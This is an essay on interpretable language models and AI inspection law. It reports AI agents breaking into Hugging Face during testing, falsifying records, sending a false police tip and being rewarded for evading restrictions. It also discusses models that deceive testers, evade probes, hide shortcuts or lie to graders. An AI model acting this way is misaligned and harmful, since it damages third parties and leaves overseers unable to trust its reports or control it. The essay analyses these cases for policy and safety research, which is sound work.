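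Some legal questions depend on what someone knew or intended, and an agent's actions may not settle them. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and mentions that Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. A complete record could prove that an agent sent the tip and show what information it had when it did. Investigators would still have to rely on the agent's written reasoning, or on imperfect tools for reading its activations, to determine whether it knew the tip was false.

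## Language models built to be interpretable

A lender can investigate its language model from the outside by using records and repeated runs. A deployment limit like the one a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 would be stricter, barring the lender from using the model unless the model could explain its own decisions. For tables of facts, a scorecard often predicts as well as an opaque model, but it can't read a bank statement or draft a letter. A capable language model could meet such a limit only if somebody built one that people can follow. Some researchers have tried to build one by removing most of a network's connections, and others by making its predictions pass through named concepts.

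### Removing most of the connections

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each neuron normally has many connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, which is equivalent to removing those connections. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, so each concept is more likely to end up in one place.

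The models learned from Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, and searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task well. A circuit is a set of neurons and other small parts, and the connections between them. The sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

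### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One sparse model uses 12 parts and 9 connections to choose the matching mark. The numbers below are simplified.

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Any word inside the quotes | 0 | 0 |

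An early layer computes both numbers, the quote detector and the quote type, for each token. When the model reaches the end of the text, a later layer uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, to find the token with a high quote detector value and copy its quote type to the current position. If the quote type is positive, the model writes a double quote, and if it is negative, a single quote.

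To test this account, Gao and colleagues froze every part of the model outside the circuit at its average value, so that it carried no information about the specific text being processed. The model still did the task. When they instead froze only the few parts inside the circuit, performance collapsed. These tests resemble the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, which can give conflicting results on explanations for a refused loan, but here the explanation passed both. The researchers caution that freezing parts at their averages is not a perfect test of faithfulness.

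Another circuit provided stronger evidence because it let the researchers predict mistakes. The circuit detects whether a Python list is nested inside another, and so needs two closing brackets, by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. In a made-up example, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But after 40 tokens the nested list's average falls to 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. The researchers found this error when they tested the full model on long lists, and ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

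### The cost of sparsity

The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, and they knew which task each one performed. Six components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have such data.

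Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If that ratio held for larger models, matching a model that cost $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

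More computation might not be enough either. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's forum announcement, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), pointed out that the circuits behind a model's goals and important decisions would presumably be much larger than a few neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

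Later work supports the idea that sparsity makes a model's parts easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

A less compute-intensive use of the method is to train a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. Gao and colleagues changed how a small sparse model represented the quote type, then used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the wrong quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training such counterparts only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception. An investigator would then have to show that the counterpart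 works like the original, which is the usual problem with post-hoc explanations.

### Predictions routed through named concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, leaves the connections in place and changes the end of the network. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. A normal language model turns its final activations directly into a score for each possible next token. Steerling-8B first splits those activations into a list of concepts. More than 33,000 of the concepts have names, which came from an automated labelling of the training text. The model learned about three times as many unnamed ones by itself. Whatever the concepts fail to capture goes into a remainder, called the residual. The score for a token *y* is then a sum:

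$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Here *k* is the strength of each named concept and *u* is the strength of each unnamed one. *K* and *U* are the directions in the activations that represent these concepts, *W* is the direction for the token, and *ε* is the residual. Because the parts add up, anyone running the model can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word.

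Suppose a lender used such a model, and it wrote "refuse" about the applicant with transfers to relatives abroad. The breakdown might look like this:

| Source | Contribution to the score for "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Named concept: consumer debt | 1.2 |
| Named concept: missed payments | 0.6 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.9 |
| Residual | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 |

The transfers could have influenced the decision through the unnamed concepts or the residual, without appearing under their own name. Guide Labs reports that named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of Steerling-8B's predictions. By the same measure, they account for 90% of the invented refusal, but named concepts account for only 60%. Guide Labs could have removed the residual, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it in tests.

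A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that carries information about gender. In the loan example, the strength of "consumer debt" might rise whenever a file contains transfers abroad. The breakdown would still be arithmetically correct, but the name would be misleading. To discourage leakage, Guide Labs fed the model the correct concept labels for part of its early training. It later phased this out because the model has no such labels when people use it.

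Everything before the concept layer is still an ordinary transformer. The breakdown can show that "missed payments" raised the score, but not how the model got that concept from the bank statement or whether it misread the statement. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that the model can trace any token to its input, to concepts and to training data. But the technical report does not claim that people can understand the whole model, and the tracing method it describes for training data finds passages that are similar to the output but did not necessarily cause it.

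The concept layer carries a much smaller penalty than sparsity. Guide Labs trained small models with and without the layer and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the company projects that it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's. However, Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models in that comparison, so applying the finding to much bigger models is an extrapolation. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

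### Ordinary neurons may be easier to read than researchers thought

Language models would not need a special design to be interpretable if people could already read ordinary ones. Researchers had mostly given up on reading individual neurons, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they had misread the evidence. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both.

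Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay presenting them a working hypothesis.

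Other research supports the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that researchers could trace circuits through ordinary neurons about as compactly as through the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), which came out of an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Bible. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

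Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that these neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similarly, autoencoder features had performed worse than probes at DeepMind.

Some experts are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a label for a neuron explains very little of what the network does with it.

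### Readable parts and explained decisions

Suppose the lender's model has a neuron for transfers abroad that activates while the model reads the applicant's statements. This shows that the model registered the transfers, but not that they led to the refusal, since the neuron might affect only a sentence that summarises her account. An investigator would have to trace what later layers do with the neuron's output, or switch the neuron off and see whether the decision changes. Even that could mislead, because other neurons may carry the same information. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

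The number of neurons is also a problem. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of one model's neurons, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests an investigator could ignore most neurons at any given moment. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons in total, though a smaller share of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

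Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, a person reading one label every five seconds would need about ten working weeks to read them for a single token, and would then have only a list of what was active. The researchers could explain why the model wrote a double quote because the quotation-mark circuit had only nine connections and they had followed every one. AI agents could read labels much faster, and Goodfire already uses agents to describe neurons. But the agents would have to summarize what they read, and someone would have to check that the summary was faithful.

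### The gap to the frontier

Steerling-8B is probably the best available indication of how far interpretable language models lag behind ordinary ones. It has eight billion parameters, while Cammarata mentions ordinary models with trillions, more than 100 times as many. It correctly answered 46.4% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, so by this rough measure Steerling-8B was about six years behind. It also solved only 8.5% of the short programming exercises in the HumanEval benchmark, at a time when Anthropic's staff were using Claude for real programming work.

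Much of this gap may be due more to money than to design. Guide Labs ran the main training in about 21 days on 320 processors, and it attributes some of the weak results to its own choices, such as training on too little mathematics and code. Nobody has shown how a concept layer would affect a frontier model. For weight-sparse transformers, the gap is much larger and comes from the method itself.

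### Creating demand or imposing a ban

Supporters of a deployment limit can argue that it would create a market for interpretable models. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) blames the opacity of AI systems on how developers build them. Adebayo runs Guide Labs and would profit from such a market, but if a concept layer really has such small drawbacks, the main obstacle may be that customers have no reason to insist on one. Opponents can reply that a limit would simply ban capable language models from the decisions it covers, because demand doesn't guarantee a scientific breakthrough.

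Which of them is right depends largely on what the law means by an explanation.

| What the law requires | Weight-sparse transformer | Steerling-8B | Ordinary frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true counterfactual for each decision | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if the user can rerun the same version |
| The contribution of named concepts to each output | Excluded, unless researchers identify the concepts | Allowed, but incomplete | Excluded |
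| A full account of the calculation | Allowed for some very simple tasks | Excluded | Excluded |

The weakest standard would create little demand for interpretable models, because existing models already meet it. The strictest would amount to a ban for the foreseeable future. The middle standard could encourage developers to add concept layers, but they might then compete to give the concepts respectable names. A regulator would need to test for leakage, for instance by removing the transfers from a file and checking whether the strength of the "consumer debt" concept changes even though the debts have not.

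The effect of a limit on opaque models also depends on the task. A lender barred from using an opaque model to decide on loans could still use one to copy the debts and late payments from a bank statement into a form, then use a scorecard to make the decision. People can check the form against the statement even if they can't follow how the model filled it in. A limit on loan decisions would therefore be a small burden for lenders. No scorecard can take over the last step in translating contracts or writing software, so the same limit would ban the use of opaque models for those tasks.

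Rudin's proposal would ban an opaque model only when an equally accurate interpretable one exists, so opaque language models would stay legal unless interpretable ones caught up. The proposal would also reward a company like Guide Labs if its models caught up, because its competitors would then have to leave that market or adopt a similar design. But a general-purpose language model performs thousands of tasks, and a regulator would have to decide for each one whether the interpretable model was good enough.

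## Whether the law should require inspection of frontier models

Limits on opaque models in lending or public administration apply when someone uses a model to make a decision, but frontier models can cause harm before that. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators studied the incident but could not run the main model involved. A law could require developers to let inspectors examine a model's internals, but it would have to define what inspectors should look for and what a clean result would prove.

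### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days there over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers' main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

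About 95% of the agents ran on a single research model. The investigators could not query it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's report or OpenAI's account. Henry develops probes and so has a stake in the subject, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone examined the model's internals.

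The investigators therefore depended on text, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. METR also estimates that the agents falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had other AI agents read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved in the break-in. METR found that they made errors and often adopted the hacking agents' point of view uncritically. It did not catch them lying but could not rule it out.

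Researchers might have used the model's activations to check whether the written reasoning was faithful. This may still be possible even if the developer did not record them, because running a saved transcript through the same model again should closely reproduce them. However, most of the transcripts had small gaps, and the results would be hard to interpret. Henry cites the view of DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques struggle with large models working as agents on long tasks.

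OpenAI could answer some questions from text alone. It reviewed agents' reasoning from earlier training and found that training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around restrictions, and that this behaviour had become more common during one training run. The outside investigators did not check this finding because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

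### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI expanded its system for monitoring written reasoning after the incident. It stated in its technical report that the expanded system, had it been running at the time, would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests like this one.

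The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about much of what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim about an incident it had already studied. An alarm is also useful only if people act on it. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

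In this incident, a legal duty to monitor tests and respond to alarms would probably have helped more than a duty to inspect activations. Inspection would matter more for a model that did not write down what it was doing.

### Models that never reach the market

A deployment limit would not have prevented the break-in, because nobody was using the main model to approve loans or treat patients. A rule requiring inspection before release would not have covered that model either, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but the copy involved ran inside OpenAI without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

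OpenAI was testing how dangerous the models' skills were, which is the kind of test that safety laws encourage. A law that requires such tests therefore also has to require developers to contain the models during testing. To cover research prototypes, the law would have to apply from the time a developer first gives a sufficiently capable model access to tools, whether or not the developer plans to sell the model.

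The EU's AI Act may have this gap. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and secure their systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties apply once a model is on the market, and this model never was. This is arguable, because under the Act's preamble, models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

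The definition of a reportable incident also matters. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal published in June, would require developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The break-in apparently injured nobody, so it would have counted only if it met another part of the definition, such as significant damage from a catastrophic risk. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July, lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident without requiring an injury, so it would cover the break-in more clearly.

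### Amodei's change of position

In April 2025, Amodei argued that interpretability was urgent but not ready for a mandate. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how such systems work. But he expected a reliable "MRI for AI" to take another five to ten years. If both estimates were right, such AI could arrive at least three years before the means to inspect it.

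He nevertheless opposed requiring companies to inspect their models, at least at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require. He proposed that they disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones were behaving more responsibly. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, so that democracies could use part of their lead in AI to make interpretability work.

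By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

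Neither the essay nor Anthropic's framework, which fills in the details, mentions interpretability. An outside evaluator could ask about a developer's interpretability results, since the framework entitles evaluators to reasonable answers to relevant questions. But the framework would not require the developer to produce such results or the evaluator to look for them.

This omission matters little for some of the four risks. Testers can find out whether a model can write dangerous software by asking it to, provided that it is not hiding its ability. The omission matters more for loss of control, because a model might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Amodei made this point in 2025, when he compared testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He considered the method unreliable, though not necessarily useless. His 2026 proposal would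 require tests for loss of control, but it does not explain how evaluators should get around this problem.

The two positions are still compatible. Amodei may think imperfect tests are better than none, and that interpretability is still too immature to require by law. An evaluator could also assess the safeguards around a model without knowing what the model would do if it could escape them. But the essay doesn't make this argument, so it leaves open whether he now expects inspection to become compulsory.

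### What the disclosure laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are close to Amodei's earlier position. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as the essay, notes that both states already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards. The framework explains how the developer evaluates catastrophic risks, and a system card describes a model's capabilities and risks. California's law also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, and to send state officials summaries of their assessments of those risks.

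In the EU, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with Article 55. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and, in many cases, independent evaluators, but leaves developers considerable freedom to choose their methods.

None of the three appears to require anyone to examine a model's activations, so a developer can apparently comply by relying entirely on behavioural tests. A developer that does examine activations can describe the results in its system card as part of its evidence that the model is safe.

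This is consistent with how such laws have developed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. If that pattern continues, the law will require inspection only after most developers already do it.

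### The case for waiting until models can be inspected

A stricter law would bar frontier models from high-impact uses until someone could inspect them. The argument for this is strongest for uses such as controlling weapons or a power grid, where a single failure could be irreversible. Testers can measure how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, but a model that recognises tests might behave well in all of them. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that researchers cannot fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve. Waiting is also easier than withdrawing a model once hospitals or armies depend on it.

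Few people defend this limit in full. The House of Lords committee proposed something similar for AI in general in 2018. Amodei accepted the main premise in 2025, when he wrote that he was very concerned about deploying extremely powerful systems without a better grasp of interpretability, but he did not propose a ban. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, suggests considering restrictions on some systems before anyone develops them, though its concern is broader than interpretability. It also points to nuclear regulators, who can inspect operating plants and see proprietary information.

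*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, makes the mildest proposal. It recommends that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses, for example by counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. An agency could still buy an opaque model if its advantages were large enough.

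The main objection to a full limit is that there is no agreed test for models to pass. The memo concedes that even ranking companies' interpretability efforts may be premature. Nuclear inspectors can compare a reactor with well-understood physical limits, but AI inspectors have no comparable description of a safe network. A regulator would have to invent a standard or ban every frontier model from the covered uses.

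If the regulator invented a weak standard, companies would have a strong incentive to meet it and do no more. They could even train a model until the inspection tool found nothing. Henry mentions an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero. They needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, and a developer might well have both. This resembles the accidental penalty at Google, after which a model mentioned its shortcuts less often but took more of them.

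An inspection requirement imposed only by the United States could also let developers elsewhere take the lead while American companies wait. Amodei predicted in 2025 that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown essentially impossible. In 2026 he proposed that democracies coordinate their safety rules, which would also give companies compatible standards to follow.

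The strength of this objection depends on how long the delay is. A three-week inspection would do a developer little harm, but a developer that had to wait five to ten years for a reliable one could lose the market. Rules can also help an industry. The memo cites an American national security commission's warning that leaders will not adopt AI systems that seem unreliable, which suggests that understandable models might sell better.

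The investor David Sacks raised a more general objection, accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the offices that issue American driving licences). Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The reply works for Amodei's proposed tests, because evaluators can already carry out many of them. It does not work for a full limit, because AI developers, unlike aircraft makers, would not know what they had to demonstrate.

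For now, a full limit would be a ban with no clear way to end it. Such a ban may be justified for a few uses, such as launching weapons, if the potential harm is great enough to rule out any system that might deceive its testers. But a legislature that wants one should defend it on those grounds and not present it as an inspection requirement.

### A standard for valid findings

The law can rely on inspections only if two competent inspectors who examine the same model would usually reach the same conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. Two peer-reviewed studies offered contradictory accounts of how small neural networks learn the same kind of mathematical operation. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. A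 regulator who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

Small choices in an experiment can produce such disagreements. One common method, activation patching, tests whether a component of a network contributes to a behaviour. Suppose a model reports failed software tests honestly unless it learns that an automated grader will read its report, in which case it writes "passed". The inspector records the component's activations while the model lies. She then runs the model on a prompt without the grader, replaces that component's activations with the recorded ones, and measures the effect:

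$$\Delta_F(k)=F(\text{honest run with component }k\text{ replaced})-F(\text{honest run})$$

*F* measures how strongly the model favours the lie. It could be the model's internal score for "passed" minus its score for "failed", or the probability that the model writes "passed". The figures below are invented for a model that can write only one of these two words.

| | Score difference, report 1 | Score difference, report 2 | Average rise in score difference | Average rise in probability of lying |
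|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run | −6 | −1 | | |
| Component A replaced | −2 | −1 | 2 | 5.8 points |
| Component B replaced | −6 | 1 | 1 | 23.1 points |

Component A matters more if the inspector uses scores, and component B matters more if she uses probabilities. Both calculations are correct. A developer allowed to choose the measure after seeing the results could point the inspector towards the less embarrassing component.

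Lan and colleagues recommend that researchers doing such studies test an explanation on new data, report cases where it fails, and intervene in the network instead of relying on correlations. They also recommend running the method on a meaningless case, such as a network with random weights. If the method produces an equally convincing explanation there, the original explanation is worth little. For a legal inspection, it would be sensible to also require inspectors to choose their measures and prompts before they see any results.

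Lan and colleagues do not think the field is ready for fixed rules. They propose an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing published findings, post failed replications and debate guidelines, which professional auditors could later adopt. They warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist, because a study can follow every item and still be wrong. This approach would suit researchers better than regulators, who need to tell a company in advance what it must do. A regulator could require companies to follow the current version of the guidelines and update that requirement every year, as building codes do with technical standards.

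A valid finding also has to be useful. Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well the researchers have tested that action. By their standard, a report that "layers 7 and 9 interact" is of little use to a developer looking for a fault. A finding that a component makes the model lie to graders, and that switching it off stops the lies without harming other abilities, would give a regulator a specific change to require.

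DeepMind's interpretability team and other researchers want interpretability methods to be compared with simpler ones. In one benchmark, prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. A mandate should therefore let developers use whichever method best detects or fixes the problem. Otherwise, companies might pay for an elaborate examination of activations when a cheaper behavioural test would have found more.

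### Proving that a mechanism is absent

The hardest thing for an inspector to prove is that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because she would have to rule out every part of the model, every combination of parts and every input that might activate them. Proving that one exists only requires finding it and showing what it does. Orgad and colleagues ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Behavioural tests are not enough because they don't reveal how a model makes decisions, but interpretability has not solved the problem either.

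Behavioural tests can only put an upper limit on how common a problem is. If a model behaves well in a million randomly chosen conversations, statisticians can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about three per million. In a billion conversations, that would still allow up to about 3,000 failures. The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. If a model misbehaves only after a certain date or on a real company's network, a million tests without that trigger would not reveal the problem.

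An inspector who looks inside the model does not have to guess the trigger, but there are too many combinations of neurons to test them all. Switching off every pair of the roughly 286,000 neurons that matter for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take about 41 billion runs, and a mechanism for deception might involve hundreds of neurons. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive testing of frontier models would take too much computation to be practical.

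Even a complete list of labelled features could mislead. Lan and colleagues describe "absorption", in which a feature that seems to represent a concept sometimes fails to activate when the concept is present. An inspector who saw an inactive "deception" feature therefore could not conclude that the model was being honest. Lan and colleagues also cite research suggesting that several different circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well, so finding a harmless explanation does not rule out a harmful one.

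Defining what the law should prohibit is also difficult. A model that can write a convincing villain or play poker has to represent deception somehow. The inspector is looking for a tendency to deceive the model's developers or users, which may use the same components. A law against every mechanism that could produce deception would probably ban all capable language models.

Inspection can still make a dangerous mechanism less likely, as long as someone has measured how often the inspectors miss one. Suppose a regulator gives them a mix of harmless models and models with planted mechanisms, then applies the results to a new model:

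$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{clean result})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)c}$$

Here *p* is the probability before the inspection that the model is dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous models that the inspectors catch, and *c* is the share of harmless models that they clear. If *p* is 10%, *s* is 90% and *c* is 95%, a clean result lowers the probability of danger to about 1.2%. If real mechanisms are harder to find than planted ones and *s* is really 30%, the probability falls only to 7.6%. Nobody knows which value of *s* is closer to the truth for frontier models, because researchers have few confirmed natural examples on which to test their tools.

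The law should therefore not ask a developer to certify that a dangerous mechanism is absent. An honest developer could not sign such a statement, but one that had hardly looked might. It would be better to require a report of which parts of the model the inspectors examined, what they found, and how many planted mechanisms they caught with the same methods. A regulator could then demand stronger safeguards where the inspection was weak. The report would not prove that a dangerous mechanism is absent, but it would stop companies from treating a failure to find one as proof.

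### Access for outsiders

Orgad and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers often justify their work by the dangers of frontier models, yet many of these models are closed to them. Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and examining it instead, but calls this a proxy. The smaller model might lack the relevant mechanism.

Outsiders who do get access usually depend on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic's proposal would change some of the terms under which METR worked at OpenAI.

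| | METR's investigation at OpenAI | Evaluators under Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Any relevant question about models, catastrophic risks and safeguards |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | The developer's most capable models |
| Documents | Transcripts and other data that OpenAI shared | Unredacted risk reports and system cards |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Evaluators withhold confidential information but can otherwise generally publish freely |

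METR was mostly positive about its access. OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided more data after the team pointed out gaps. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received a larger set, which led them to revise and expand their report significantly. METR also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

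METR acknowledged a conflict of interest. It depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It stood by its conclusions but admitted that these concerns had influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions. Such a conflict could exist even if its staff were completely honest. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access and editorial independence that American crash investigators have, and suggested that the law require companies to do so after sufficiently severe incidents.

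According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the work. Some developers are moving in this direction voluntarily. Anthropic, which already has an arrangement with METR, is in early discussions about evaluations with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

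A right of access would not be enough if companies could choose their own inspectors. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer hires the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that a common fund pay for their work. The framework acknowledges that there is not yet a mature field of independent evaluators. A law that immediately required inspection of every frontier model would put heavy demand on a few dozen experts, many of whom work for the developers.

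A narrower duty would be easier to start with. After a serious incident, the law could require a developer to preserve the model's weights and complete transcripts, and to let an independent investigator run the model under secure conditions. This duty would have applied to OpenAI's research prototype even though OpenAI never released it. Investigators would be trying to explain a known event, so nobody would need to agree on what a safe network looks like.

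### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who copied a frontier model's weights could run the model without safeguards, and details of its design are valuable to competitors. Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information, and would require those with sensitive access to maintain security in proportion to the possible harm. METR's researchers worked at OpenAI's offices, which also reduces the risk.

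These measures protect the weights but can prevent the public from checking the findings. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. A court or regulator could review such redactions privately, so that the developer would no longer make the final decision about what counted as secret. European courts can do this when a credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret.

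Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that knows exactly which probes and planted mechanisms they will use can train its models to pass. But inspectors who run their tests on the developer's computers may reveal them. One solution would be a sealed computer at the developer's site that holds both the model and the tests and releases only agreed results, so that the developer could not read the tests and the inspectors could not take the weights. Somebody independent would have to build and check that computer, and neither METR's arrangement with OpenAI nor Anthropic's framework provides for such a computer.
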